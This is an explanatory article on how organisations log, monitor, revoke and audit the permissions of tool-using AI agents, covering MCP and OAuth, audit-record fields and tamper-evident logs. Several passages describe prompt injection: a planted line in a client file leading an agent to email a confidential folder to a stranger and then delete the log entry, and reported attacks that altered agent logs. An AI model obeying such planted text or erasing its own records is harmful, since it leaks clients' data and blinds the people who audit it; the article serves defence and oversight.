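# Logging, revoking and auditing the permissions of running AI agents

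## What is an AI agent's permission, and where is it checked?

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop with tools. The software first gives the model a task. The model then outputs a request to use a tool, the software runs the tool and returns the result, and these steps repeat until the task ends. An agent can use its tools to read and send email, query a database, change files or execute code. Each of these actions depends on a permission that a person or organisation granted.

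Organisations keep control of an AI agent's permissions through logging, monitoring, revocation and auditing. Logging means recording permissions and their use. Monitoring means watching what the agent does while it runs, in time for someone to step in. Revocation means withdrawing a permission that would otherwise still hold. Auditing means checking, usually afterwards, whether the agent had the right permissions and kept within them. All four depend on someone knowing what the agent may do and which component can stop it from doing anything else.

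### One email, from request to delivery

Suppose a consulting firm gives an employee an agent. The agent is allowed to read one client's folder, summarise it, and email documents from it to one outside lawyer. The firm's recorded decision to allow this, including its limits and who approved it, is a *grant*. The actions and resources that the grant covers are its *scope*. The agent's software presents an *access token*, a digital credential, to show that the agent holds the grant. An *authorization server* issues grants and tokens and can revoke them.

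The employee asks the agent to summarise the folder and send the signed contract to the lawyer. The message first goes to the *harness*, the software that runs the agent, carries out its tool calls and usually writes its log. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) describes what happens next in agents of this kind. The harness combines the message with stored memory and descriptions of the available tools, then passes everything to the model as text. The harness can already refuse a request at this stage, for instance by accepting messages only from listed accounts.

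The model outputs structured text that names a tool, say `send_email`, and supplies the lawyer's address, a subject line and the contract as an attachment. This is a *tool call*, a request for an outside system to read, write, send or compute something. Nothing has left the firm yet, and the model holds no credential. Its training may lead it to decline some requests, but this does not reliably prevent the call, since different wording or a different document in its context may still produce it.

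The harness parses the text, extracts the tool and its arguments, and attaches the access token, which it holds. Its programmers can make it check the recipient against a list or wait for the employee's approval, and refuse the call if either is a problem. The call then reaches an *enforcement point*, often a gateway in front of the tool, which allows or refuses each call before it takes effect. It checks the token and its scope, and the firm can set it up to check the recipient and the attachment too.

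Once the request passes the enforcement point, the mail tool presents its own credential to the mail service. The mail service is the last party that can refuse the request, for example because an administrator has suspended the account. After it hands the message to the lawyer's mail server, nobody at the firm can stop the message. The harness receives a confirmation and adds it to the text that the model reads in the next round.

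Two kinds of check occur along this path, and people often confuse them. *Authentication* establishes who is making a request, and *authorization* determines whether that party may do this particular thing. A valid token can show that the call to the mail tool comes from the firm's agent without showing that the employee wanted this contract sent to this address.

### What MCP and OAuth contribute

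Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard that the AI company Anthropic published in November 2024 and gave to the Linux Foundation's Agentic AI Foundation in December 2025. @IT's *「MCPはもう特別な存在ではない」* explains that a shared standard reduces the number of connectors needed between *n* models and *m* services from *n × m* to something closer to *n + m*. The current version of the specification is dated 28 July 2026, and *A More Predictable Release Cycle for MCP* (Delimarsky and Soria Parra, 2026) gives 30 March 2027 as the target for the next.

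In MCP terms, the harness contains a *client*, and a *server* offers the tools. A real deployment also has authorization servers and downstream services, such as the firm's mail system, and one client may deal with several servers that each rely on a different authorization server (Tabata, 2026, *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*).

MCP relies on OAuth for permissions, a family of standards that let a person give software limited access to an account without sharing the password. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) describes the sequence. In the example, the client first calls the mail tool's server without a token. The server replies with the web status code 401, information for finding its authorization server and, usually, the scope the operation requires. The client opens the employee's browser, the employee approves, and the authorization server issues an access token. It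 may also issue a refresh token, which the client can later exchange for new access tokens without opening the browser again.

From then on, the client must send the access token with every request, and the server must confirm that the token was issued specifically for it. If the token is invalid or expired, the server returns another 401. If the token is valid but its scope is too narrow, the server should return a 403 with a list of the missing scopes. The client can then make a *step-up* request for both the scopes it requested earlier and the new ones, so that the agent keeps the permissions it still needs. An agent's permissions can therefore grow during a task, and the step-up sequence includes no step that reduces them.

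Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) forbids the mail tool from forwarding the client's token to the mail service. The tool must instead use a separate token issued by the mail service's own authorization server. This is partly for the sake of auditing. According to Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices*, a forwarded token can make the mail service's log show a request under an identity other than that of the server that sent it. The email in the example therefore involves two tokens held by two different programs, and revoking the first does not revoke the second.

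The July 2026 revision also made it easier to check calls one at a time. According to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), it removed protocol-level sessions, so each request now carries its own protocol version and capabilities. New request headers name the method and the tool, and @IT notes that a gateway can use them to handle authorization before a call reaches the server's code. A gateway that reads only those two headers can detect that an agent is sending an email, but not to whom, because the recipient is named further inside the request.

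Authorization in MCP is optional, so a given agent may not benefit from all of this. A server that runs on the employee's own machine and communicates through the machine's standard input and output does not follow the sequence; it takes its credentials from the local environment. Dhamsania (2026), in *MCP has tightened its authentication rules four times*, also warns that older servers may not have kept up with the changes. Knowing that an agent uses MCP is therefore little evidence that anything checks its calls.

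### Whose authority does the agent use?

OAuth describes the relation between a person, a client and a service. An agent adds parties in between. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, arrange them in a *principal hierarchy*, where a principal is any party whose authority or accountability matters to a tool call:

- **Layer 0, the user.** The employee, whose request is the source of the authority. The layer also includes people whose data are at stake, here the client.
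- **Layer 1, the operator.** The firm, which configures the agent, chooses its tools and supplies its credentials. It may prohibit things that the employee asks for.
- **Layer 2, the orchestrating agent.** The main agent, which breaks the task into steps and picks the tools.
- **Layer 3, sub-agents.** Helpers that the main agent starts, such as one that only writes the summary.
- **Layer 4, tool endpoints.** The folder and the mail service, where the action takes effect.

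The *delegation chain* is the path by which authority passes from the employee to the mail service. Authority should narrow at every step. For example, a sub-agent that writes a summary does not need permission to send mail. In practice, the main agent may give a sub-agent a partial description of the task and a credential that identifies the software but not the employee. The mail service can then authenticate the caller but cannot connect the call to the employee's request.

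The hierarchy shows authority but not the movement of information, which Surapani and colleagues map separately. The folder appears on both maps because the agent exercises authority over it and also reads text from it that may influence the next call. Much of the difficulty with agent permissions comes from this double role.

### Why the single tool call is the unit

Surapani and colleagues argue that a system should decide on authorization at each tool call instead of once at the start. One reason is that each call involves the model that chose the action, the employee who wanted the work done, the harness that holds the credential and the service that receives the request, which can all be different parties. The other reason is timing, since a consent screen appears before anyone can say which calls the agent will make, and a log entry written after the fact cannot undo an email that has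 been sent. Checking every access at the moment of use is an old principle in computer security, called *complete mediation*.

A call can be described by seven items: the chain of principals, the operation, the target, the arguments, the delegated scope, the time and session, and the evidence of where the instruction came from. An ordinary OAuth scope such as `email.send` specifies the operation and little else. It omits the recipient and the attachment, which are *effect-setting arguments*, meaning that they determine what the call does. An OAuth extension named Rich Authorization Requests can carry these details in structured form, but a person or program must still translate the employee's natural-language instruction into them.

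Calls that are harmless individually can do damage in sequence, and checking only the current call will miss this. For instance, an agent permitted to read a confidential file and to send email can leak the file by doing one after the other. Surapani and colleagues therefore want checks to take earlier steps into account. That is not enough for the example agent, whose job is to read the folder and then email from it. A rule against sending after reading would make the agent useless, so the protection has to come from limits on which document goes to whom.

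The reasoning for the single call is persuasive, but it rests on a narrative review of 89 sources rather than a trial comparing designs. The reviewers describe the underlying principles as well established and their own contribution as bringing them together.

### The confused deputy

Now suppose one document in the client's folder contains a line telling any reader to send the complete folder to an unfamiliar address. An outsider could have planted the line in a file that the client passed on in good faith. The model reads it along with everything else and produces a call to `send_email` with the new address. The harness attaches a valid token. The mail service recognises the caller, and the scope `email.send` covers the operation, so the service sends the folder even though the employee never authorised the email.

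Computer scientists call this the *confused deputy* problem, in which a program uses its legitimate authority on behalf of a party that has none, because it cannot tell which request that authority was meant to serve. Older software received the misleading request as an explicit instruction, whereas an AI agent encounters it in content it has permission to read. A probabilistic component then decides how to interpret that content.

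An enforcement point that compares the recipient with the grant would stop this email but not a subtler one. If the planted line asks the agent to send the right lawyer a confidential memo from the same folder, the recipient and folder are both correct, and only the employee's actual request shows that something is wrong. A stricter design removes the general right to send mail and gives the agent a reference that works only for the signed contract and the lawyer's address, so there is no wider authority to misuse. Security researchers call such designs *object-capability* systems. Surapani and colleagues found no agent framework that applies the idea from end to end.

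MCP's documents use the term "confused deputy" for a related but different attack. There the deputy is a server that connects many clients to one outside service. An attacker registers their own client and sends the user a link. Because the user's browser still stores an earlier approval, the consent screen does not appear, and the attacker gets access. The documents prescribe separate consent for each client. This would not stop the attack that uses the planted line in the folder, because the employee has already approved the client involved.

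### Where a check can sit

Surapani and colleagues distinguish six places for an enforcement point. The table applies them to the example.

| Place of the check | Information available there | Weakness for the example agent |
|---|---|---|
| Guard next to the model | Tool name and arguments | A call by another route escapes it |
| Harness | The task, earlier steps, sub-agents | It covers only agents in the same framework |
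| Wrapper around the mail tool | Recipient and attachment | Hidden side effects of the tool stay out of view |
| Tool server or gateway | Token, resource, operation | The employee's request and the planted text may be missing |
| Sandbox around the process | Files, network, running programs | It cannot tell a permitted email from a forbidden one |
| Mail service | Account and operation | Often only the mail tool's credential arrives |

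A check close to the model has the most information about the task but the least power to enforce a decision, and the reverse is true of a check close to the mail service. The paper therefore recommends several layers of checks, which slow each call and give the firm more rules to maintain.

The table leaves out instructions to the model, such as a line in its prompt against emailing strangers, because, as Pirch and colleagues explain, only the model enforces them and later text can override them. They compare the model to an untrusted user of a computer and the harness to the operating system's kernel, the core program that controls access to everything else. In all four agents they examined, however, the code that controlled access to files ran with the same privileges as the code that processed incoming text, so an attacker who took over the text-processing code would also get past the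 access controls.

### Tools that the agent picks as it goes

A firm can work out beforehand which files and services a conventional program will touch, but an agent receives a goal, and the model picks the tools while it works. Pirch and colleagues show that even when an agent follows a *skill*, a written description of how to do a certain job, its tool calls can vary with the model, the task and the surrounding text. The example agent might find that the contract is a scan and request a conversion tool that the firm did not foresee when it wrote the grant.

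The tools available to agents also change. Surapani and colleagues cite a count of 177,436 agent tools created in public MCP repositories between November 2024 and February 2026. If an administrator adds a tool to an agent's list, or a provider changes what an existing tool does, the agent can do more than before, even though no one has changed its code or reviewed the permissions it was granted.

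A firm can respond by granting broad permissions in advance, which leaves the agent with *standing permissions*, permissions that stay valid when no task needs them. Or it can grant narrow permissions and let the agent ask for more when it needs them. MCP's step-up requests support the second approach, as does Elicitation, which Anthropic made generally available on some Claude plans in November 2026. @IT's *MCPサーバがスキルも提供する「Skills over MCP」 ClaudeとClaude Codeで何ができる？* reports that a server can use Elicitation to pause in the middle of a call and ask the user a question, for example before it deletes data. This gives the employee a chance to refuse once the recipient and the attachment are known. Surapani and colleagues warn that people approve such questions mechanically when there are too many.

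Asking a person for approval also requires someone to be there to answer. *The New MCP Roadmap* (Soria Parra and Delimarsky, 2026) acknowledges that MCP authorization assumes a person who approves access in a browser, while a growing share of callers are agents that run in the cloud under their own identity, act for an absent user, or pass narrower authority to sub-agents. The maintainers have prioritized a standard for those cases in coming releases. Until it exists, each firm has to devise its own way to show a mail service that a sub-agent running overnight is still acting within what the employee allowed.

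## What should be recorded when a permission is granted, changed or used?

To check an agent's permissions later, a firm needs three kinds of record. A *configuration record* describes how the firm set up the agent before a run. A *change record* describes each decision to grant, narrow, renew or withdraw a permission. A *use record* describes each tool call, including calls that an enforcement point refused.

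Records of grants, changes and uses cannot replace one another. Suppose that at 09:00 a manager allows the example agent to email any document in the client's folder to the outside lawyer. At 11:00 she narrows the grant to the signed contract, and at 11:40 the agent emails the lawyer a memo from the same folder. The use record shows a permitted recipient and a file from the right folder. Only the change record shows that the permission to send the memo ended forty minutes earlier. The firm also has to keep the old version of the grant. If the authorization server overwrites it at 11:00, nobody can tell later whether an email sent at 10:30 was within the agent's scope.

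### Configuration and changes

The configuration record should identify the model, its instructions, the available tools, the sub-agents it may start and the rules at each enforcement point. It should include each tool's version number, because providers can change their tools. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) lets each firm choose the format of the rules, provided that the firm keeps versions of them and people can review them. The document is a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards. The IETF's working group on workload identity has since adopted the draft and replaced it with draft-ietf-wimse-aims. The requirements described here come from the version of 6 July 2026 and may still change.

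A change record should contain the old and new scope, the person who approved the change, the reason and the time. The firm should also record renewals and step-up requests, so that an investigator can trace every access token to the grant behind it. When a permission is withdrawn, the firm should record when someone decided to withdraw it and when each enforcement point began to refuse the agent, because the permission keeps working in between.

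If the employee clicks "yes" when the agent's window asks her to confirm an email, the click alone does not count as authorization under the IETF draft. The harness must tie it to a grant that the authorization server issued, so the change record should identify that grant. The record should also preserve what the employee saw on the screen, because a click on "Send email?" is weak evidence that she agreed to a particular recipient and attachment.

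The employee's original request is worth keeping for a similar reason. The draft does not cover how to translate her request into scopes. If the scopes are broader than what she asked for, every later entry will still show the agent acting within its permissions, and an auditor will need her original words to find the error.

### One entry for one email

The table below gives a full use record for the email that sends the signed contract to the lawyer. The last column compares the record with the minimum that Kasselman and colleagues set for audit events.

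| Field | Value in the example | Question it answers | In the draft's minimum? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 14:03:22 UTC | When did it happen? | Yes |
| Correlation identifier | Task 5821, call 14 | Which other entries belong with this one? | Yes |
| Agent | Agent c41f | Which agent made the call? | Yes |
| Configuration | Version 12 | How had the firm set it up? | No |
| Person | Employee 207 | For whom did it act? | Yes, if there is one |
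| Delegation chain | Employee, main agent, mail tool | How did the authority get there? | Only the person and the agent |
| Grant | Grant 17, version 3 | Which permission did it rely on? | No |
| Token | Fingerprint of the token | Which credential did it present? | No |
| Tool and operation | Mail tool, `send_email` | What did it try to do? | Yes |
| Recipient | The lawyer's address | Who would receive the email? | Not by name |
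| Attachment | Document 88, version 2, with fingerprint | What would leave the firm? | Not by name |
| Source of the instruction | Employee's message 3; files read since | What could have prompted the call? | No |
| Approval | Employee 207 at 14:03:10 | Did a person agree to this email? | No |
| Risk state | No active alerts | Did a security warning affect the decision? | Yes, if it affected the decision |
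| Decision | Allowed under rule set 31 | Did the rules permit it? | The decision, but not the rule version |
| Result | Accepted by the mail service | Did the call take effect? | No |

The draft's minimum also includes revocations and other corrective steps, along with their causes. These belong in the change record. A refused call needs the same fields as a successful one, plus the rule that led to the refusal. The result needs its own field because an agent may have permission to send an email that the mail service then rejects.

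The most serious gap in the draft's list is that it omits the arguments that determine an action's effect. If a firm records only the minimum, the entry for a contract sent to the lawyer could look the same as the entry for the complete folder sent to a stranger. A firm could record the recipient and attachment under "action requested", which is on the list, but the draft does not require it to. Surapani and colleagues include the arguments among the seven items that describe a tool call, so their account is the better guide here.

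The field for the source of the instruction helps investigators find out what prompted a tool call. *Clawed and Dangerous* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical coding agent that follows instructions planted in a bug report, leaks the developer's credentials and deletes the project's history. The log contains only a series of tool calls that look legitimate. If it also listed the texts the model had read before each call, an investigator would know where to look. The list would not prove which text caused the call, because the harness can observe what went into the model but not what the model relied on.

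### Connecting entries from different systems

The harness, the gateway, the mail tool and the mail service may each keep a log. Connecting their entries for one email requires a shared *correlation identifier*, a label that each component copies into its own record and passes on with the request. Timestamps are a poor substitute because clocks differ between machines, and an agent with several sub-agents may make several similar calls within a second.

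It helps to log one identifier for the employee's task and another for each call. An investigator can then use the task identifier to find everything the agent did for the employee, and the call identifier to match different records of the same email. Each entry should also identify the call that started it, so that the investigator can trace a sub-agent's work back to the main agent's request.

Kasselman and colleagues describe *transaction tokens* that can carry such an identifier through the internal parts of a tool. The tool exchanges the agent's access token for a short-lived one tied to a single transaction and its details, such as an amount of money. If someone changes those details, the token no longer matches the transaction. But the identifier is useful only as long as every component preserves it. If the outside mail service ignores the firm's identifier, the mail tool has to record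 the service's own message number alongside the firm's identifier. The draft requires an identifier in each audit event but only recommends that monitoring systems connect events across services.

### Naming both the person and the agent

Suppose the agent logs in to the mail service with the employee's password. The service records that employee 207 sent an email, just as it would if she had written it herself. She cannot use the log to show that the agent acted without her instruction, and an investigator cannot use it to count the agent's emails. If the log instead names only the agent, and several employees use that agent, nobody can tell whose request led to the email.

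An access token can identify both an agent and the person or system it acts for. The draft by Kasselman and colleagues uses the `client_id` field for the agent and the `sub` field, short for subject, for the person or system. The service that receives the token must use both fields to decide whether to allow the request, so it can also log them. A static API key, a fixed secret that a program sends with its requests, contains neither field. If five agents share a key, their calls appear to come from one caller.

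The agent's name in the log must also always refer to the same agent. IDPro's *Assembly Required*, an article from an association of identity professionals, notes that most agent instances run for only seconds or minutes. A log may therefore refer to thousands of instances that no longer exist when someone reads it. *Workload Authorization Grant* (Carleton, 2026), a separate draft from an Anthropic employee, gives each agent an opaque identifier that the platform never assigns to another agent. Without that rule, a log entry from March could point to an agent created in June.

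Two names are enough when the employee's agent makes the call itself, but not when it passes the work on. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which one agent gives a task to another, which picks a third-party skill that calls an outside service and gets sensitive data back. The log shows which agent called the service, but not which agent started the task or that the skill was picked during the run. An investigator could blame the last agent for a decision made earlier in the chain. The record therefore needs to include the whole chain, and each component has to add its own part as it hands over the work.

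### Measuring what a log contains

Nian and colleagues offer a way to judge whether records are good enough. They call a system *auditable* if it keeps enough trustworthy evidence for someone to determine whether the agent complied with policy and who was responsible. An audit verdict has five parts, each depending on a different property of the record. The paper provides two measures for each property.

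A small example shows how the measures work. An agent takes eight steps, all relevant to the firm's rules. It reads three files and starts a sub-agent, which writes a summary. The main agent then tries to email the lawyer a memo, but the gateway refuses. The employee approves a second email with the contract attached, and the agent sends it. The log omits the refusal and the approval. Its entry for the sent email includes the tool and the time, but not the recipient or the attachment.

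| Property and question | Measures | Score in the example |
|---|---|---|
| **Action recoverability:** what happened? | *Action coverage rate:* share of relevant steps in the log. *Record fidelity:* average share of needed fields in the entries that exist. | Six of eight steps, or 0.75. With four needed fields per entry, fidelity is 5.5 ÷ 6, or 0.92. |
| **Lifecycle coverage:** in what context? | *Lifecycle phase coverage:* share of the run's phases that the log reveals. *Gap burden:* total length of the missing phases. | Four of six phases, or 0.67. The gap is two steps. |
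| **Policy checkability:** did it comply? | *Structural policy decidability rate:* share of rules that the log can settle. *Audit detection latency:* time from a violation until the log makes it detectable. | One of four rules, or 0.25, as explained below. No latency, since the log reveals no violation. |
| **Responsibility attribution:** who was responsible? | *Attribution completeness:* share of relevant steps with a full chain of responsibility. *Attribution chain depth:* average number of links recovered. | If the log names only the sub-agent for the summary, five of eight steps, or 0.63. Average depth is 11 ÷ 8, or 1.4. |
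| **Evidence integrity:** can anyone trust the record? | *Integrity strength:* four levels from no protection to digital signatures. *Verification cost:* time needed to check the protection. | Depends on how the firm stores the log. |

The missing refusal and approval would show an investigator that the gateway stopped one attempt and that a person approved a different one. Without them, the last email could be an ordinary first attempt or a successful way around the rules. Nian and colleagues report that existing tracing tools rarely represent retries, approvals and handovers as separate phases. They also point out that phase coverage does not show whether a missing phase never happened or was never recorded. Explicit markers at the start and end of each phase may help.

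Record fidelity is 0.92 in the example even though the two most important fields in the log are missing. The measure gives every entry equal weight, so five complete records of routine steps offset one poor record of the email. A firm that relies on this average should at least calculate it separately for calls that send information outside.

The paper counts a run as auditable if seven of its ten measures reach thresholds that the firm sets. The other three, detection latency, chain depth and verification cost, describe the quality and burden of an audit. The paper gives no guidance on what the thresholds should be and no formal proof that five properties are enough, and the group has not tested all five together on a deployed system. The framework works best as a checklist for designing records, and a score of 0.9 is not a safety rating. Calculating the coverage rate also requires knowing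 how many relevant steps occurred, which the log itself cannot establish.

### One missing field

The example scores low on policy checkability because its log can be used to check only one of the four rules. The agent may read only this client's folder, email only the lawyer, send only the signed contract, and send an email only after the employee approves it. The log records which folder the agent read, but not the recipient, the attachment or the approval.

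Nian and colleagues therefore allow three results when someone compares a rule with a log: *comply*, *violate* and *undecidable*, written ⊥. Unlike a failed search for evidence, an undecidable result will not change if someone searches the same log for longer. The framework covers *structural policies*, which are rules that a program can check from recorded fields. It excludes rules such as "do not disclose anything that could identify the customer", because someone has to interpret the text.

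Proposition 1 in the paper gives a condition under which a missing field makes a rule undecidable. Let $F_\pi$ be the set of fields needed to decide rule $\pi$, and let $S_\pi$ be the set of steps whose records could help decide it. If $S_\pi$ is not empty and some field in $F_\pi$ is absent from the records of every step in $S_\pi$, then $\pi$ is undecidable from that log.

An investigator can decide the rule only if every field in $F_\pi$ appears somewhere in the combined records of the steps in $S_\pi$. The needed field $f$ appears in none of those records, so the rule remains undecidable.

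Omitting one field from a log can make a whole class of rules impossible to check, however many entries the log has. If the firm's software never records recipients, no one can use the log to check that only the lawyer received the emails. Nor can anyone check for banned addresses, emails outside the firm or the number of recipients per day.

The paper acknowledges that the result is not deep, and its limits matter in practice. It treats every field in $F_\pi$ as necessary, but some violations can be detected without all of them. If a rule permits emails only to the lawyer and only before 18:00, an email at 22:00 breaks it regardless of the recipient. The proposition also covers only fields that are missing from every log entry. If the log records the recipient of one email but not of the next, the condition does not apply, even though nobody can check the second email against the rule.

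A firm should write its rules first and derive the log fields from them. For each rule, someone can list the facts needed to show a violation and confirm that a component with those facts records them. Omissions are difficult to repair afterwards. Investigators may find a missing recipient in another system's records, but they cannot recover a value that left no trace.

Recording the fields need not slow the agent much. Nian and colleagues cite tests of Aegis, a tool from their own group that checks each call before it runs and records its arguments, output, time and decision. Over 1,000 consecutive calls, Aegis added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call, while a model typically takes 1 to 30 seconds to respond. Aegis recorded the session and the component that made the call, but not the full delegation chain. Nian and colleagues list capturing the rest as an open problem.

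### Personal data and secrets in the log

The stronger objection to a complete log is that it can expose private information. If the harness records the full output of every tool call, the log will contain every file the agent reads. The firm then has a second copy of the client's folder, which may be open to technical staff who have no permission to read the original. The employee's requests may also contain private information.

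An attacker who finds an access token in a log can use it until it expires or someone revokes it. Kasselman and colleagues advise services to log a token's identifier or a *hash* of the token, a fingerprint calculated from its contents. Investigators can use either one to match a call to its token, so they lose almost nothing if the log leaves out the token itself.

Documents and addresses are harder, because they may be the evidence that an investigator needs. Each way of protecting them has a price:

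| Option | What the firm does | What an investigator loses |
|---|---|---|
| Selective recording | Logs full details of emails but only file names for reads | The text that the agent read, and any planted instruction in it |
| Redaction | Removes names, addresses or passages before storage | The removed values, and with them any rule that depends on them |
| Hashed arguments | Stores a fingerprint of the recipient or document | The ability to read an unknown value; a suspected value can still be compared |
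| Access limits | Encrypts sensitive fields and restricts who can open them | Time, especially if a second person must approve access |
| Short retention | Deletes sensitive fields after a set period | Evidence for complaints that arrive later |

Hashing may not hide a value when there are few likely ones, because anyone who can read the log could calculate fingerprints for the firm's known contacts and see which one matches. Including a secret key in the calculation prevents this, but then the investigator needs access to the key. If the agent changes even one word in the contract before sending it, the fingerprint no longer matches, and the investigator learns that the file is different but not how.

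Proposition 1 also applies to redaction. Removing every email address from the log before storage makes the rule about the lawyer undecidable for the entire log. It is safer to keep the addresses in an encrypted field and hide them from ordinary readers. Retention periods can also differ by field, within legal limits. For example, the decision and identifiers might stay for years and the contents for a few months.

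Nian and colleagues acknowledge that detailed records conflict with data-protection rules that require firms to keep only the personal data they need. They list redaction, restricted disclosure and encryption as plausible remedies but do not establish which preserve enough detail for an audit.

For the example agent, a reasonable compromise is to record the lawyer's address in an encrypted field, identify the attachment by document number, version and fingerprint, and leave the text of the files out of the log. The firm can then check the rules about the recipient and the attachment without copying the folder. But the agent could still paste the confidential memo into the body of an email that has the right recipient and attachment. The body is also an effect-setting argument, so the firm has to keep an encrypted copy of it for as long as it wants to be able to investigate such an email.

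## How can a log be protected against alteration?

Pirch and colleagues found that most AI agents write their logs to a simple text file that skills or tools can overwrite. They then attacked the logs of four agents, each on a freshly restored virtual machine, while a monitor in the operating system reported what the agent did to its files. Although the attacker could only send the agent chat messages, the attack succeeded on three of the four agents, including one whose developers had made security a main goal.

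A detailed log is of little use if the agent it records can delete entries. Suppose the planted line in the client's folder makes the example agent email the complete folder to a stranger. A second planted line could then make the agent delete the log entry for that email.

A log is *tamper-proof* if nobody can alter it, and *tamper-evident* if checking it reveals any alteration. Most of the methods below only make a log tamper-evident. Crosby and Wallach (2009) argue in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* that it may be impossible to stop insiders with high-level access from altering a log, but that a good system should guarantee that others can detect the alteration.

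### Restricting who can write

The simplest improvement is to stop the agent's tools from writing to the log. The firm can run the logging code under a separate account and give only that account write access. An agent that follows a planted instruction then cannot use its file tool to change the log, although an attacker who takes over the logging code can still alter it.

*Append-only* storage allows new entries but prevents changes to old ones. Pirch and colleagues recommend append-only or tamper-evident storage for agents. With append-only storage, an attacker who takes over the logging code can add false entries but cannot change earlier ones. Linux has a setting that makes a file append-only, but an administrator of the machine can turn it off, edit the file and turn the setting back on, after which the file will look normal.

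Only physical media come close to being tamper-proof. Schneier and Kelsey point out in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines* that no cryptographic method can prevent someone from deleting entries. Preventing deletion takes hardware such as a write-once disk or a paper printout, and they mention that Cliff Stoll once attached a printer to a networked computer for this purpose. Even a printout can burn or go missing. Crosby and Wallach note in their slides that the security of a commercial write-only appliance depends on the appliance working correctly.

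### Linking entries in a hash chain

SHA-256, a widely used *hash function*, turns a text of any length into a 32-byte fingerprint, and changing one letter of the text gives a completely different result. A *hash chain* calculates each entry's fingerprint from both the entry and the previous fingerprint:

$$h_i = H(h_{i-1} \| e_i)$$

Here $e_i$ is entry number $i$, $h_i$ is its fingerprint, $H$ is the hash function, and $\|$ joins two pieces of data end to end. The chain begins with an agreed starting value, $h_0$. Each fingerprint therefore depends on its own entry and every earlier one.

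In a simplified example, each entry is a three-digit number and the starting fingerprint, $h_0$, is 0. Each new fingerprint is the last three digits of the sum of the entry and 7 times the previous fingerprint. Unlike this calculation, a real hash function also makes it impractical to find a different entry with the same fingerprint.

| Entry | What happened | $e_i$ | Original $h_i$ | $h_i$ if entry 2 changes to 456 |
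|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent reads the client's folder | 210 | 210 | 210 |
| 2 | The employee approves an email with the contract | 455 | 925 | 926 |
| 3 | The agent emails the contract to the lawyer | 318 | 793 | 800 |
| 4 | The agent emails the complete folder to a stranger | 702 | 253 | 302 |

Suppose someone edits entry 2 to make it look as if the employee approved sending the complete folder. The edit changes the entry from 455 to 456. An auditor who recalculates the fingerprint gets 926, but the stored one is still 925. If the editor also changes the stored fingerprint to 926, the mismatch moves to entry 3, where the auditor gets 800 but the log has 793.

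Now suppose someone leaves entry 2 alone and deletes entry 4. The remaining fingerprints, 210, 925 and 793, are all correct, so the auditor cannot tell from the log that it once had a fourth entry.

The chain also fails if someone edits entry 2 and then recalculates everything after it. The new fingerprints, 926, 800 and 302, match the edited entries. Recalculating them requires no secret, because the formula is public.

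The auditor can detect both the missing tail and the rewritten chain with a *checkpoint*, a signed summary of the log at one moment that another party keeps. Suppose the client received the checkpoint "four entries, last fingerprint 253" just after the agent sent the last email. The shortened log has only three entries, and the rewritten log ends in 302, so neither matches the checkpoint. A note inside the log would not work, because anyone able to rewrite the chain could rewrite the note too.

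### Signatures and who holds the key

The logging software can use a private key to add a *digital signature* to each fingerprint, and anyone with the matching public key can verify the signature. An attacker who can edit the file but does not have the private key then cannot produce a valid new chain.

Signatures do not reveal that entries have been deleted from the end of a log, because the signatures on the remaining entries are still valid. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026), which proposes a system for agents that work across organisations, includes a short test of its own signed log. The check detected forged signatures and changes to an entry's identity, model, time, tool or arguments. It did not detect entries deleted from the end, because nothing recorded how many entries the log should have.

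A signature also does not protect a log from whoever holds the signing key. The firm in the example could edit an entry, recalculate the chain and sign it again before an audit. Nian and colleagues rank signed logs highest on their scale of integrity strength because a third party can verify them without relying on the original system. But the scale does not account for who holds the key, so a log that the firm can rewrite can still reach the top level.

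### Keys that change after every entry

An attacker who takes over the logging machine will usually find its signing key there. *Forward security* limits the damage by changing the key after each entry and erasing the old one, so that the stolen key is no use for forging the past. Schneier and Kelsey describe such a method, which also appears in their journal article *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics* (1999). It works as follows:

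1. The logging machine shares a secret starting key, $A_0$, with a trusted machine elsewhere.
2. For entry $j$, the logging machine extends the hash chain to a new value, $Y_j$. It then calculates $Z_j = \mathrm{MAC}_{A_j}(Y_j)$. A *MAC*, or message authentication code, is a fingerprint that only someone with the key can produce.
3. It calculates the next key by hashing the current one, $A_{j+1} = H(A_j)$, and erases $A_j$. (The full formula also includes a fixed label.)

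A hash function is easy to calculate forwards but impractical to reverse. An attacker who breaks in after entry 100 finds key 101 and can calculate key 102, but not key 100, so they can't forge the earlier entries. They can't read those entries either, because the machine encrypts each one with a key that it derives from the authentication key and then erases. The trusted machine still has $A_0$, so it can calculate every key and check the complete log. But if the attacker breaks in before the machine has erased key 100, entry 100 is unprotected too.

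The attacker can still delete entries, say 91 to 100. But they would need key 91 to write valid replacements or a valid closing entry, and the machine has erased it. When the trusted machine next receives the log, it finds a gap or a missing closing entry. A crash could also leave the log without a closing entry, so someone has to find out whether a crash or an attacker was responsible.

Forward security does not protect what the machine writes after the break-in, because the attacker then controls its entries. The method also protects the firm better than it protects the client. Anyone who has $A_0$ can check the log but can also forge all of it, so if the firm runs both machines, the client has to trust the firm.

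A manual page at linuxmanpag.es describes an ordinary logging program that encrypts each log entry with its own key, derives the next key from it and then discards the old one. The program also keeps a running authentication code for the complete log in a separate file, which is used to check for missing entries. This check works only if an attacker cannot replace that file with an older copy.

### Checking one entry without reading the whole log

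To check a single entry in a hash chain, an auditor has to work through all the entries between that entry and a checkpoint. For a log with 80 million events, Crosby and Wallach put the size of such a proof at 800 megabytes. Their own design, which arranges the fingerprints in a *Merkle tree*, needed 3 kilobytes.

transparency.dev's *Verifiable data structures* explains the tree with four records. The log first hashes each entry separately, which gives $t_1$, $t_2$, $t_3$ and $t_4$. It then hashes them in pairs and hashes the results again:

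$$t_{12} = H(t_1 \| t_2), \qquad t_{34} = H(t_3 \| t_4), \qquad t_{1234} = H(t_{12} \| t_{34})$$

The last value, $t_{1234}$, is the *root*. Changing any entry changes its hash, then the hash of its pair, then the root. A checkpoint for the complete log therefore needs only the root, the number of entries and a signature.

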